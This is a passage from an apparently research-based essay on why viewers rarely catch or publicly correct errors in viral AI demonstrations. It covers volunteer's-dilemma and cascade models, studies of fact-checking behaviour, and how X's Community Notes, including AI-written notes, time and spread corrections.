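Other surveys suggest that this habit is common. Shoufan and Esmaeil asked 63 computer engineering students how they identify hallucinations. Slightly more than half of the students' usable comments described judging the answer itself, for example as illogical, too general or too long. The rest described ways of checking it, and 30% of those involved going back to the same AI, for example by asking it again. The students were good at describing fabricated citations, probably because anyone can look up whether a paper exists, but subtler errors may have been just as frequent.

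In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations, 18% said they hadn't, and 14% weren't sure. Participants couldn't remember errors they hadn't noticed, so those who were unsure may have given the most careful answer.

Kelley and colleagues say that researchers have done little work on how people check AI output in ordinary life. The closest thing to a measurement comes from the Pew Research Center, which analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, people clicked on a link in the summary about 1% of the time.

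The 1% figure is an imperfect measure of how often people check AI answers. They might run another search or already know the answer, and many searches aren't worth checking. Someone might also click on a source to read more, without doubting the summary. But the links were right there, and so few clicks are hard to reconcile with the idea that most people routinely compare AI output with its sources.

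People seem to use evidence when someone shows it to them. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people judged true, slightly false and very false AI answers to general questions. According to Shoufan and Esmaeil, those with access to web search results were significantly better at detecting the hallucinations. This result is more encouraging than the freelancers', perhaps because the questions were easier to look up. Recchia and colleagues had deliberately used questions that people couldn't answer by pasting them into a search engine.

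### Which findings apply to someone watching a short video?

Knowledge neglect and fluency probably apply best to viewers of viral demonstrations. Both occur when people are simply taking in a sentence, as viewers do, and people miss the error in the Moses question even after a warning. Hearing the sentence narrated over smooth animation might make the problem worse, although none of these experiments tested that.

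Detection rates like 84%, or even 26%, are probably too high for the average viewer of a viral demonstration. Participants in the studies knew they were supposed to judge the AI answers, and many were paid, but the average viewer has no such task. Unlike the medical trainees, viewers can look things up, but the Pew figures suggest that few will bother for a video they are about to scroll past.

How much viewers defer to the AI is less clear. Recchia and colleagues gave people a system that knew more than they did and asked them for the right answer, so trusting it was a good strategy. A viewer doesn't need an answer, and may be hoping to see the product fail. In the 2025 survey, people who were very concerned about AI had more than four times the odds of saying that it often makes mistakes, compared with people who weren't concerned. Viewers like that will doubt more of what they see, including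 what is correct.

Most viewers do no research, so the finding that research can increase confidence in a wrong answer hardly applies to them. It applies to the few who do research, such as reporters and bloggers, whose corrections other people are likely to read.

Averages also don't show how well the best viewers can do. Of the ten people who researched the 48 questions without AI answers, two got 90% and 88% right, more than any of the 106 freelancers. An audience of a million presumably includes thousands of people that skilled. But those two had agreed to research every question, while a skilled viewer has to decide that a number in a video is worth 20 minutes of research.

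## Why do viewers who have doubts say nothing?

When a skilled viewer wonders whether to spend 20 minutes checking a number in a video, perhaps a million other people could check it too. Knowing this can make the viewer less willing to check the number, and less willing to speak up if they find an error. It can also make them more willing, because the first person to catch a famous company's mistake may gain some fame.

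### People check less in company

In 2017, Youjung Jun, Rachel Meng and Gita Johar of Columbia Business School published eight experiments on whether people check claims less when others seem to be present. More than 2,200 American adults took part online, according to Information Today Europe's *Fact checking and group think*. Pacific Standard's *Why Facebook Is Fertile Ground for Fake News* describes the first experiment, in which 175 people read 36 headlines on an imitation news site. They could mark each one true or false, or flag it for fact-checking. About half of them saw only their own username. The others, who also saw the names of 102 people supposedly logged on, flagged fewer headlines.

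Columbia Business School's *Fake News Finds Fertile Ground Online* reports that, on the imitation news sites, people who thought others were present flagged about 35% fewer statements on average. The presence of others seemed to affect whether people checked a claim but not whether they believed it. They were largely unaware of this, and greatly underestimated how much other people's presence would sway them.

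Another experiment showed 371 people the same headlines, either on a news site or as Facebook posts. On the news site, people again flagged fewer headlines when they saw the extra names. In the Facebook format, they flagged few headlines whether or not they saw any names, perhaps because using Facebook already feels like being among other people. If so, watching a video on X probably feels that way too. But people may also have been less careful with the Facebook posts because they are used to scrolling past them.

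The researchers considered whether people leave the work to others, think it polite to take others at their word, or feel safer in a crowd and lower their guard. Columbia Business School reports that the evidence mostly supported the third explanation. People still flagged fewer statements when their pay depended only on their own answers, and when they knew that the names might belong to people who had finished weeks earlier. People in the group setting flagged nearly twice as many statements after an exercise that put them in a vigilant frame of mind.

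That exercise doesn't separate the explanations very well, because it reminded people of their duties and responsibilities, which should also discourage them from leaving the checking to others. Johar herself told HealthDay's *You're Less Apt to Fact-Check Fake News When It's on Social Media* (2017) that people might check less partly because they expect others to do it.

People also flagged more statements when they expected the group to see their flags (18%, against 11% when they thought their flags were anonymous). This seems to conflict with Vithanage's study, in which Australian students were reluctant to dispute posts, something the researchers attributed to concern for reputation. But flagging a headline for a later check contradicts nobody and may make a person look careful, while telling OpenAI in public that its chart is wrong is riskier.

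The effect reduces objections, but it isn't enough to silence a large audience. If the presence of others makes each viewer in the first section's worked example 35% less likely to check, the expected number of objectors falls from 2 to 1.3, and the chance of at least one objector falls from 86% to 73%. Nobody knows whether a million viewers would have a stronger effect than 102 names did. The eight experiments agree, but one team ran them all, so they aren't independent replications.

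### The volunteer's dilemma

If several viewers have checked and know about the error, any one of them could correct it for everybody. But doing so takes time and may attract abuse, so each would prefer that someone else did it. Diekmann (1985) modelled this kind of situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*.

Let *n* be the number of people who know about the error. Everyone gets a benefit *b* if at least one of them speaks, and each person who speaks loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. They all decide at the same time. Someone who speaks gets *b* − *c* for certain. Someone who stays silent gets *b* if any of the other *n* − 1 people speaks, and otherwise gets nothing.

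If everyone else were certain to speak, a person would do better to stay silent, and if everyone else were certain to stay silent, a person would do better to speak. So if they all follow the same strategy, it is stable only if each speaks with a probability *p* that makes speaking and silence equally good:

*b* − *c* = *b* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)].

This simplifies to (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*b*, so each person stays silent with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)). The chance that all *n* of them stay silent is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, or

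(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

If speaking costs a fifth of what the correction is worth to each person, *c*/*b* is 0.2, and the formula gives these results:

| People who know | Chance that a given person speaks | Expected number who speak | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 16% | 1.6 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1.6% | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00016% | 1.6 | 0.20 |

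Each person's chance of speaking falls almost exactly as fast as the group grows. Unlike in the many-eyes formula, adding people therefore doesn't make it more likely that someone speaks, and the chance that everyone stays silent even rises slightly. But *n* counts only the people who know about the error. In the worked example, twenty of the million viewers had confirmed it, and the chance that all twenty would stay silent is 18%.

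Real groups do better than the theory predicts. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) tested groups of up to about 100 people. Each person could pay €5, or €8 in some groups, so that everyone in the group would receive €10. For a group of 103 people with the lower cost, the theory predicts fewer than one volunteer on average and a 50% chance of none, but about 22 people volunteered. All sixteen groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, while many groups of three had none.

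Some people apparently like to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George* (2017), Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo gave $10 to everyone in a small group except one person. The others had 30 seconds to volunteer to give up $1 or $4 to help that person, and only the first volunteer had to pay. Someone who cared only that the person got help would do best to wait until the last moment in case someone else volunteered. Yet between 15% and 36% of participants, depending on the conditions, volunteered at the first possible moment. If each of the twenty viewers who knew about the error had a 15% chance of being this eager to help, the chance that nobody spoke would be at most 4%.

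Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, reaches a similar theoretical result by assuming that people are somewhat averse to ambiguity. Under that assumption, large groups always include some people who are certain to volunteer.

Diekmann's model also assumes that people decide simultaneously, whereas viewers can look at the replies and wait. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by other economists in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that would benefit them all. Someone invested in about 84% of the groups, but in two-thirds of those it happened only at the very last moment. A video has no deadline, so viewers waiting for someone else to speak may wait for days or forget. This would lengthen the detection lag even if somebody eventually spoke.

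A more basic problem is that the model assumes each person gains more from a correction than they lose by making it. A stranger gains almost nothing from a public correction of Gouda's share of the cheese market, probably too little to justify the trouble of writing one. When *c* is larger than *b*, the model predicts that nobody will speak, even if only one person knows. But Nate Hake did speak, and people who correct AI demonstrations must often have reasons that the model leaves out, such as enjoying it or wanting the attention.

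### Trusting the people who came first

Some viewers lose their doubts when they see that other people have none, a process economists call an *information cascade*. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed how it can mislead a whole crowd of sensible people.

Suppose that a demonstration contains an error and that viewers give their verdicts in public, one after another. Each has a private hunch that is right 70% of the time. Later viewers can see the earlier verdicts but not the hunches behind them, and before anyone has spoken they consider an error as likely as not. A cascade can then start like this:

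1. The first viewer has a wrong hunch and says that the demonstration looks fine.
2. The second viewer also has a wrong hunch and agrees. The chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.
3. The third viewer correctly suspects an error. But two equally reliable hunches point the other way, so the demonstration is 70% likely to be fine on the evidence available. The third viewer rationally ignores the correct hunch and approves.
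4. The fourth viewer knows that the third would have approved in any case, so the third verdict adds no information. The fourth viewer is in the same position as the third and approves too, as does everyone after that.

A thousand approvals then contain no more information than the first two. If the first two viewers disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the process starts again with the third. Each pair of hunches has a 0.09 chance of both being wrong and a 0.49 chance of both being right, so the crowd eventually settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time (0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49)). If fifteen people with equally reliable hunches voted in secret, the majority would be wrong only 5% of the time.

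Real cascades are less stable. In long laboratory sequences, some people keep following their own hunches, which gives later participants new information and can reverse a mistaken cascade. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch also stressed that cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence. One statement from someone who clearly knows more can overturn widespread approval, as Thomas Bloom's reply to Kevin Weil did.

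On social media, viewers see a count of likes and shares instead of a sequence of verdicts. In *Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation*, Avram, Micallef and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of such counts using an online game that about 8,600 people played over 19 months. The game showed players real news articles, half of them from unreliable sources, each with a random number of likes and shares. Players could share an article, like it, fact-check it or skip it. The higher the number on an article from an unreliable source, the less often players fact-checked it and the more often they liked or shared it. The same happened, less consistently, with articles from mainstream sources.

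The like and share counts were random, so they must have caused the difference in fact-checking. The reported correlation of −0.97 between the counts and the rate of fact-checking uses averages for broad bands of counts, so it shows that checking fell steadily as the counts rose, but not by how much. Players also earned points for fact-checking unreliable articles, an incentive that viewers of a launch video don't have.

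Avram and colleagues suggest that people treat likes as endorsements from many independent sources. Likes usually aren't independent, since people often like what others have already liked, and some of the accounts may be fake. In a 2013 experiment on a news site, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments a single fake upvote as soon as they appeared. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote these comments, and their final ratings were 25% higher on average. A fake downvote had no such lasting effect, because later readers offset it. If demonstrations work the same way, the effect of early praise would last longer than that of early criticism, though the experiment measured readers' approval of comments, not the comments' accuracy.

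Viral demonstrations also reach many people more than once, which may discourage checking. Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang (2025), in *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, gave people news items with a button that told them whether each was true. More than a year later, 111 of the participants came back and saw some of the same items mixed with new ones. They were about 15 percentage points less likely to press the button for items they had seen before. The researchers take this as evidence that familiarity lowers people's interest in checking. But they had given participants the correct answers at the end of the first session, so some may have skipped the button because they remembered the answers.

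### Mistaking silence for agreement

A viewer who has doubts may say nothing because they think no one else has any. Psychologists call it *pluralistic ignorance* when most people in a group privately hold a view but each believes that the others don't. For example, when nobody understands a lecture, each student sees that no one else is asking a question and assumes that the others are following.

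A 1968 experiment shows how strongly other people's calm can affect whether someone reports a problem. Bibb Latané and John Darley had people fill in questionnaires in a room while smoke came in through a vent. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. If people in groups of three had behaved the same way independently, somebody would have reported the smoke in 98% of the groups, but somebody did in only 38%. Among participants who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, just 10% reported it. Some participants may have left the job to others, but the smoke threatened everyone in the room, and the actors were plainly doing nothing about it. The participants probably took the others' calm as a sign that the smoke was harmless.

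Online viewers can't see each other's faces, but they can see comments, and comments may give a similarly false impression. Someone who read only the comments of Vithanage's students, for example, would have overestimated how much the students believed. The experiment didn't test whether readers make this mistake. An online audience also has an advantage over people in a smoky room, since a stranger anywhere in the world can post a doubt that everyone else can read.

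In 1974, the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a related idea, the *spiral of silence*, in which people who believe they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes their view look rarer than it is, so more of the people who hold it go quiet.

Some evidence from social media fits this. In 2013, the Pew Research Center asked 1,801 American adults about Edward Snowden's revelations of government surveillance. Of these, 86% were willing to discuss the subject in person, but only 42% of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about it on those sites. Facebook users were about twice as willing to join a discussion on the site if they thought their network agreed with them.

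However, the overall effect appears to be small. A 2018 meta-analysis of 66 studies by Jörg Matthes and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.10 between how much support people thought their opinion had and how willing they were to express it. The correlation was about as weak online as offline. Noelle-Neumann also meant the theory to apply to morally charged issues, on which nobody can prove the other side wrong, whereas a viewer who says that a bar is the wrong height can prove it with a screenshot.

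Solomon Asch tested almost exactly this situation in the 1950s. He asked people to say which of several lines was the same length as another line, after a group of actors had all given an obviously wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about a third of the time. Viewers of OpenAI's faulty GPT-5 charts had a similar task, yet people objected on the day of the launch. Asch's participants were in a room with a unanimous group, and when one other person gave the right answer, they went along with the majority only about a quarter as often. An audience of a million is unlikely to stay unanimous about an error so easy to see, and once one person has posted a screenshot of it, others need little courage to agree.

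Speaking up can also become easier as more people do it. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) adds this to Diekmann's game by making each volunteer's loss shrink as the number of volunteers rises. If the loss is small enough to begin with, a larger group can be more likely to produce a volunteer. This seems to describe a pile-on better than the original game, in which each objector loses the same amount no matter how many others object.

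### When does exposing an error pay?

The attention people get for speaking up can outweigh the drawbacks. In some sessions, Bergstrom and colleagues announced at the end who had paid to help. When helping cost $1, this raised the share of people who volunteered at once from 22% to 36%. When it cost $4, the share rose only from 15% to 19%, well within the margin of error. Even the larger difference is only suggestive, but it makes sense that a little recognition would make up for a small effort and not for a large one.

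Money doesn't obviously have the same effect. In the experiment with the button, by Bodishtianu and colleagues, people who were paid a bonus of 20 cents for each correct judgement checked no more often than the others. A later test with a $1 bonus gave the same result. But people were allowed only nine checks for 18 items and were already using about seven, so a bonus couldn't have increased checking much. People who planned to discuss an item with friends or family did check it more, perhaps because they didn't want to embarrass themselves.

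An objector can't count on getting attention. If a correction has a 10% chance of being heard, as in the worked example, making it is worthwhile only if the attention would be worth more than ten times the effort. A journalist or a popular blogger is much more likely to be heard than an expert with forty followers, even if the expert knows more. The wrong source may also get the credit, as when Fortune named Reuters, not Grant Tremblay, as the first to report Bard's error.

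Rivals have a motive to point out errors and an audience to hear them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called OpenAI's claim about the Erdős problems "embarrassing", but Bloom, a mathematician with no product to sell, had explained what was wrong with it. As far as is known, none of the first people to object to the errors in the launch demonstrations worked for a competing lab. Competitors may therefore be better at spreading an objection than at finding the error, although some could have tipped off a reporter or posted under a pseudonym.

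Viewers who have doubts are most likely to speak up in the hope of attention when the company is famous and the error is funny, quick to confirm and visible in one picture. The GPT-5 charts met all of these conditions. The flawed explanation of lift met only the first, and objections to it circulated mostly among technical readers.

Objections can also get attention just for being entertaining. News outlets especially liked Dmitri Brereton's objection about the vacuum cleaner, although it was at least partly a false alarm. A viewer who had noticed only that Gap's operating margin was wrong would have had little reason to expect the correction to spread.

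## How quickly and how far do corrections spread?

After a viewer posts an objection to a viral demonstration, other people still have to see it. On X, the first objections usually come quickly. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of over 2.2 million posts, in which 99.3% of the misleading ones received a disputing reply within two hours. People dispute true posts too, so this doesn't show that the replies singled out the errors. Replies are easy to miss because viewers have to open the post and scroll. X shows a Community Note directly under the post, but in the same study the notes took an average of 24 hours to appear.

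### How X decides which notes to show

Community Notes began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first, X showed whichever note had the most helpful ratings, but volunteers tended to approve of notes from their own political side. X then switched to an algorithm that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. A note now goes through these steps:

1. A volunteer writes the note, normally with a link to a source. Volunteers need an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record, and they have to rate other people's notes reliably before they can write their own.
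2. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The public can't see it yet.
3. Every hour, the algorithm recalculates a helpfulness score for every note.
4. If the score reaches 0.40 and the note passes some other tests, X shows it to everyone after a short delay.
5. New ratings can still reverse the decision until two weeks after the volunteer wrote the note, when X locks it.

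The third step is the unusual one. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the formula with which the algorithm predicts each rating:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is a baseline for all ratings, *i*ᵤ is the rater's general generosity, and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness score. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which in practice runs roughly from left to right. If both are on the same side, their product is positive and the formula already predicts a good rating, so getting one raises *i*ₙ only a little. The score rises mainly when people like a note more than their viewpoint would predict.

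This takes time because the algorithm also distrusts notes with few ratings. Laprevotte shows that its penalty works as if every note started out with about nine extra ratings of zero. Suppose that a note has *k* real ratings, and that *r* is their average after subtracting everything in the formula except *i*ₙ. The note's score is then roughly *r* × *k*/(*k* + 9), so a well-liked note needs far fewer ratings than a moderately liked one:

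| Average adjusted rating (*r*) | Ratings needed to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 72 |

The penalty keeps a handful of friends from pushing a bad note through, but it also holds back good ones. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that had passed all the main tests except the score. A third of them had good enough ratings and only needed more of the same, which many were never going to get. Among notes in that third that were at least 180 days old, 44% had received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

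The ratings also come from relatively few people. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) found that about 20% of raters supply 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters are more politically polarized than the rest. When the researchers reran the algorithm without some of these highly active raters, the set of notes X would have shown changed substantially. A few dozen very active users can decide whether the public sees a note.

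### Where the well-known delay figures come from

Researchers often repeat that notes appear after about 80% of a post's engagement has already happened. The figure comes from *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024), which draws on 286,198 notes written between January 2021 and December 2023. The notes that X showed took 15.5 hours on average to appear, and a typical tweet had received 80% of its retweets after 16 hours. The claim combines these two averages, although the retweet timing comes from tweets whose notes X never showed. Renault and colleagues add that notes appear sooner on highly visible tweets, so 80% is probably too high for a viral demonstration.

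*Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 30,791 English-language notes on 25,484 health posts, up to 4 August 2025. The median time from a post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and the median time from that note to a first verdict was another 7.2 hours. The paper adds these to get a "median delay of 17.6 hours", but the sum of two medians isn't generally the median of the total. If the verdict is "not helpful", the public still doesn't see the note.

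The 7.2-hour figure also leaves out most of the notes. Wu and colleagues found that 87.9% never left the "needs more ratings" stage. They attribute this to a lack of votes, although some of these notes may have had plenty of votes but too little agreement. Just under 10% of all health notes were eventually rated "helpful". Response times look much faster when they exclude cases that never got a response, as with the false statements planted in Wikipedia.

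*Supernotes* (2024), by Soham De and colleagues, counts posts instead of notes and reports that X never showed a note on 91% of the posts for which somebody had proposed one. The rate varies with the sample, since X showed a note on 17% of the posts in a large dataset from spring 2023. Some of the posts without a note must have been accurate, so the share without one isn't a failure rate.

### What AI note writers have changed

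In July 2025, X began allowing AI programs to write notes, and it admitted the first program on 2 September. Human volunteers still rate everything the programs write. Columbia Journalism Review reported an early count in which eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes the public saw each day. In 2026, Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that eight AI accounts wrote half of the notes the public saw.

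The most detailed figures come from X's own team. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of notes X displays per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI note-writing programs caused the whole increase, and some of their notes probably replaced notes that people would have written. But in June 2026, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had no human-written proposal, so the programs seem to have reached posts that people had not written notes for. The team's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes displayed that month.

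The Community Writer was first on 60% of the posts for which it and somebody else both proposed a note. It can't start writing a note until users have questioned the post, for example by requesting a note or asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether the post is true. X sorts these posts into feeds by how many users have raised doubts. Half the posts in the largest feed were already about three hours old when they entered it, and in the smallest feed, which requires the most doubts, half were at least ten hours old. Renault and colleagues found that half of a tweet's retweets come within five hours. The programs have sped up the writing of corrections, but they depend on human viewers to notice that something may be wrong.

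AI and human notes on X also compete for the same raters. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters liked the AI notes better, by about 10 percentage points among political moderates. Yet X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. The AI notes usually came later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes.

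A shortage of ratings also hampers X's attempt to have people and AI co-write notes. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted "collaborative notes" and revised them in response to volunteers' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that the revisions tend to improve the notes. But only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. The median collaborative note had five raters. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, so each revision needed many new raters.

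Faster notes would be of little use if they were wrong. Miller and colleagues cite research in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, though that research predates AI writers. Wu and colleagues found that only 73% of the human-written health notes that volunteers had rated helpful passed the study's checks for relevance, correctness and helpfulness. They concluded that raters often mistake fluency for accuracy. AI models did the checking, so the 73% may partly reflect the models' mistakes. The concern about fluency is still reasonable because the Community Writer uses a model trained on what people previously found helpful, and such a model will learn to write fluently if that is what raters reward.

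### What happens after a note appears?

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a visible note. They estimated what would have happened without the note by comparing each noted post with a weighted mixture of posts that had proposed notes X never showed. They chose the weights so that the mixture's views, likes and reposts had grown in nearly the same way as the noted post's until the note appeared.

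Over the next 48 hours, the posts with notes gained 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes than the comparison posts, but only 14% fewer views. Counting everything from the moment of posting, the reductions were 12% for reposts, 13% for likes and 5.5% for views. Much of the difference comes from how long the note took:

| Time from post to note | Reduction in reposts after the note | Reduction in all reposts |
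|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

The slowest notes may even have drawn attention to posts that people had stopped looking at, since those posts gained more views and replies than the comparison posts. Slaughter and colleagues caution that posts that got notes quickly may differ in other ways from those that got them slowly, so speed might not explain the whole pattern.

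Renault and colleagues got a similar result with a different method, comparing tweets whose notes had scored just above the threshold with tweets whose notes had scored just below it. A visible note cut further retweets by about half, and the researchers estimate that notes reduce a tweet's total retweets by about 16%. Users also deleted 15.8% of the tweets just above the threshold, compared with 8.6% of those just below.

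These results measure how far the original post spread, not how many people read or believed the note. Someone who scrolled past the post an hour before the note appeared may never find out that it was wrong. Some people may also have kept believing a post but been too embarrassed to share it with a correction attached.

Being corrected doesn't seem to make people more careful. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts or, for comparison, a proposed note didn't appear. It found no overall change in how much people posted or in how many of their posts an AI model judged misleading. The quarter of accounts with the most misleading posts beforehand posted 10% more after their first correction, and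 there was weaker evidence that they also posted more misleading content.

Earlier research reviewed by Mohammadi and colleagues had suggested that people post less and think harder after receiving a note. The newer study deserves more weight because it is large and has a comparison group, but its finding about the most misleading accounts concerns one subgroup and needs to be replicated. Neither result shows how a company behaves. Microsoft and Google have reputations to protect and staff who follow what people say about their ads, and each company withdrew or changed an ad after viewers objected.

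### Does false news outrun the truth?

The best-known study of how true and false claims spread is now mostly of historical interest. In 2018, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral published an analysis of stories that circulated on Twitter between 2006 and 2017 and that six fact-checking organizations had judged true or false. People were 70% more likely to retweet the false stories than the true ones. The false stories also reached more people and passed through longer chains of retweets.

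In 2021, Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalyzed the same data by comparing true and false stories that had reached similar numbers of people. The differences in how the stories had branched from person to person disappeared. False stories still spread further, but apparently they passed between people in the same way as true ones. The sample is also limited because fact-checkers choose stories that somebody might doubt, so its true stories may not be typical of true stories in general.

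The 2018 study compared false stories with other stories that were true, not with their own corrections. So it also doesn't show that corrections spread less than the claims they correct, although people sometimes cite it that way. Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of the Crowd*, mention research in which people sometimes reposted a debunking more often than the original claim. A correction can spread widely if it makes a better story than the claim, as may have happened with Google's Bard. The story of the fall in Alphabet's shares probably reached many more people than the advertisement had.

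### Readers believe wrong corrections too

Most corrections appear only as ordinary comments, never as a news story or a displayed note. Stöckel and colleagues tested the effects of such comments in Britain, Italy and Germany in 2022 and 2023. They showed 6,621 people nine social media posts each, some true and some false, on subjects such as COVID-19, climate change and 5G. For each post, they randomly assigned participants to see either no correction or one of several kinds of corrective comment. Participants said how accurate the post was and whether they would like or share it. The researchers report more than 170,000 observations, presumably because they count the three answers per post separately.

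Corrections made people rate false posts as less accurate and, in most comparisons, less worth liking or sharing. One correcting comment worked about as well as several. Adding likes or a fact-check link to the comment made no noticeable difference, although some earlier research had found that corrections needed a source to work.

The researchers also added comments that wrongly called true posts false. These "miscorrections" lowered belief in true news in much the same way. In Germany, this happened even when the post carried the logo of a respected news organization.

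Stöckel and colleagues think people process such comments superficially and are swayed by whatever they read last. In support, they found that people who did well on a test of careful thinking responded to corrections much as others did. If this explanation is right, the benefit of comments under a demonstration depends almost entirely on how often the commenters are correct, because readers do little to tell good objections from false alarms. The false alarm about Bing and the cordless vacuum cleaner fits this explanation, since it spread at least as easily as the accurate corrections of Gap's figures.

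The experiment may exaggerate the effect, since participants had to judge each post, while someone scrolling through a feed might never open the comments. But the comments came from strangers, and people may listen more to someone they know. Mosleh (2025), in *Expert Comment*, reports that people who had shared false political news on Twitter were more likely to respond to a correction if the person correcting them had first followed them or liked one of their posts. Sharing a political party made no detectable difference by itself. People who responded did not necessarily accept the correction.

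### Would corrections to AI demonstrations spread differently?

None of these studies tracked how AI announcements or claims about AI research spread, so we have to extrapolate from politics, health and general news. The basic timing should be similar. A note about a demonstration on X goes through the same algorithm and needs the same number of ratings as any other note, and a launch video, like other viral posts, has its biggest audience early. Slaughter and colleagues found larger reductions in reposts for posts with images or video than for text alone, which is mildly encouraging because most demonstrations are videos.

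AI demonstrations may be easier to correct because they are less partisan. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Request a Note*, studied 98,685 posts for which at least five users had requested a note. Volunteers were less likely to write one if the post was political, and more likely if it made factual claims. Raters of different political views should also find it easier to agree about a Windows menu than about an election. This may be one reason a note appeared on Microsoft's Copilot ad.

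That note concerned a setting anyone with Windows could look up. Notes look less promising for harder errors because, as Mohammadi and colleagues point out, volunteers often lack specialist knowledge and the specialists may never see the post. The technical readers who argued about GPT-5's explanation of lift might not have agreed on a note at all. A note on a hidden flaw may have no source to link to until somebody runs the code. AI note writers may not help much either. Li and Bakker's program did best on subjects with well-established authorities, such as medicine, and had little or no advantage over people on posts about AI-generated content. That category includes faked pictures, but it is the closest they tested to AI demonstrations.

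The way the algorithm measures disagreement may also suit AI poorly. It uses past ratings to work out which people tend to disagree, and they divide mainly along political lines. But AI has enthusiasts and sceptics on both the left and the right. A false alarm that appeals to both left-wing and right-wing sceptics could therefore appear to have broad agreement, even if everyone who understood the product rejected it.

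The team behind the Community Writer also has a conflict of interest. It works for SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, and the program uses Grok models to decide which posts need a note and what each note should say. The program may therefore draft corrections to demonstrations of Grok and of its competitors. Human raters still decide which notes the public sees, and SpaceXAI has published the program's code, so outsiders can look for bias. But raters can vote only on existing notes, so their votes would not correct the bias if the program wrote fewer notes about SpaceXAI's own demonstrations.

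## Is the absence of objection taken as confirmation, and should it be?

Many errors never get a public correction, and most viewers never see the corrections that exist. When a demonstration has no objections under it, a viewer has to guess whether people checked it and found nothing wrong or nobody checked it.

### What people infer from a missing warning

The best evidence on how people make this guess comes from research on warning labels. After the 2016 US election, Facebook began marking some false news stories as disputed. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested whether such warnings make people more inclined to believe stories without one.

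In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half true and half false. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the twelve false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. But the average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines. This *implied truth effect*, the tendency to believe unlabelled claims more when other claims carry warnings, was about a third as large as the effect of the warning itself.

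The second experiment used a more noticeable warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture, on three-quarters of the false headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on three-quarters of the true ones. The 1,568 participants said which headlines they would consider sharing:

| Headline | No stamps | Only "FALSE" stamps | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
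| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

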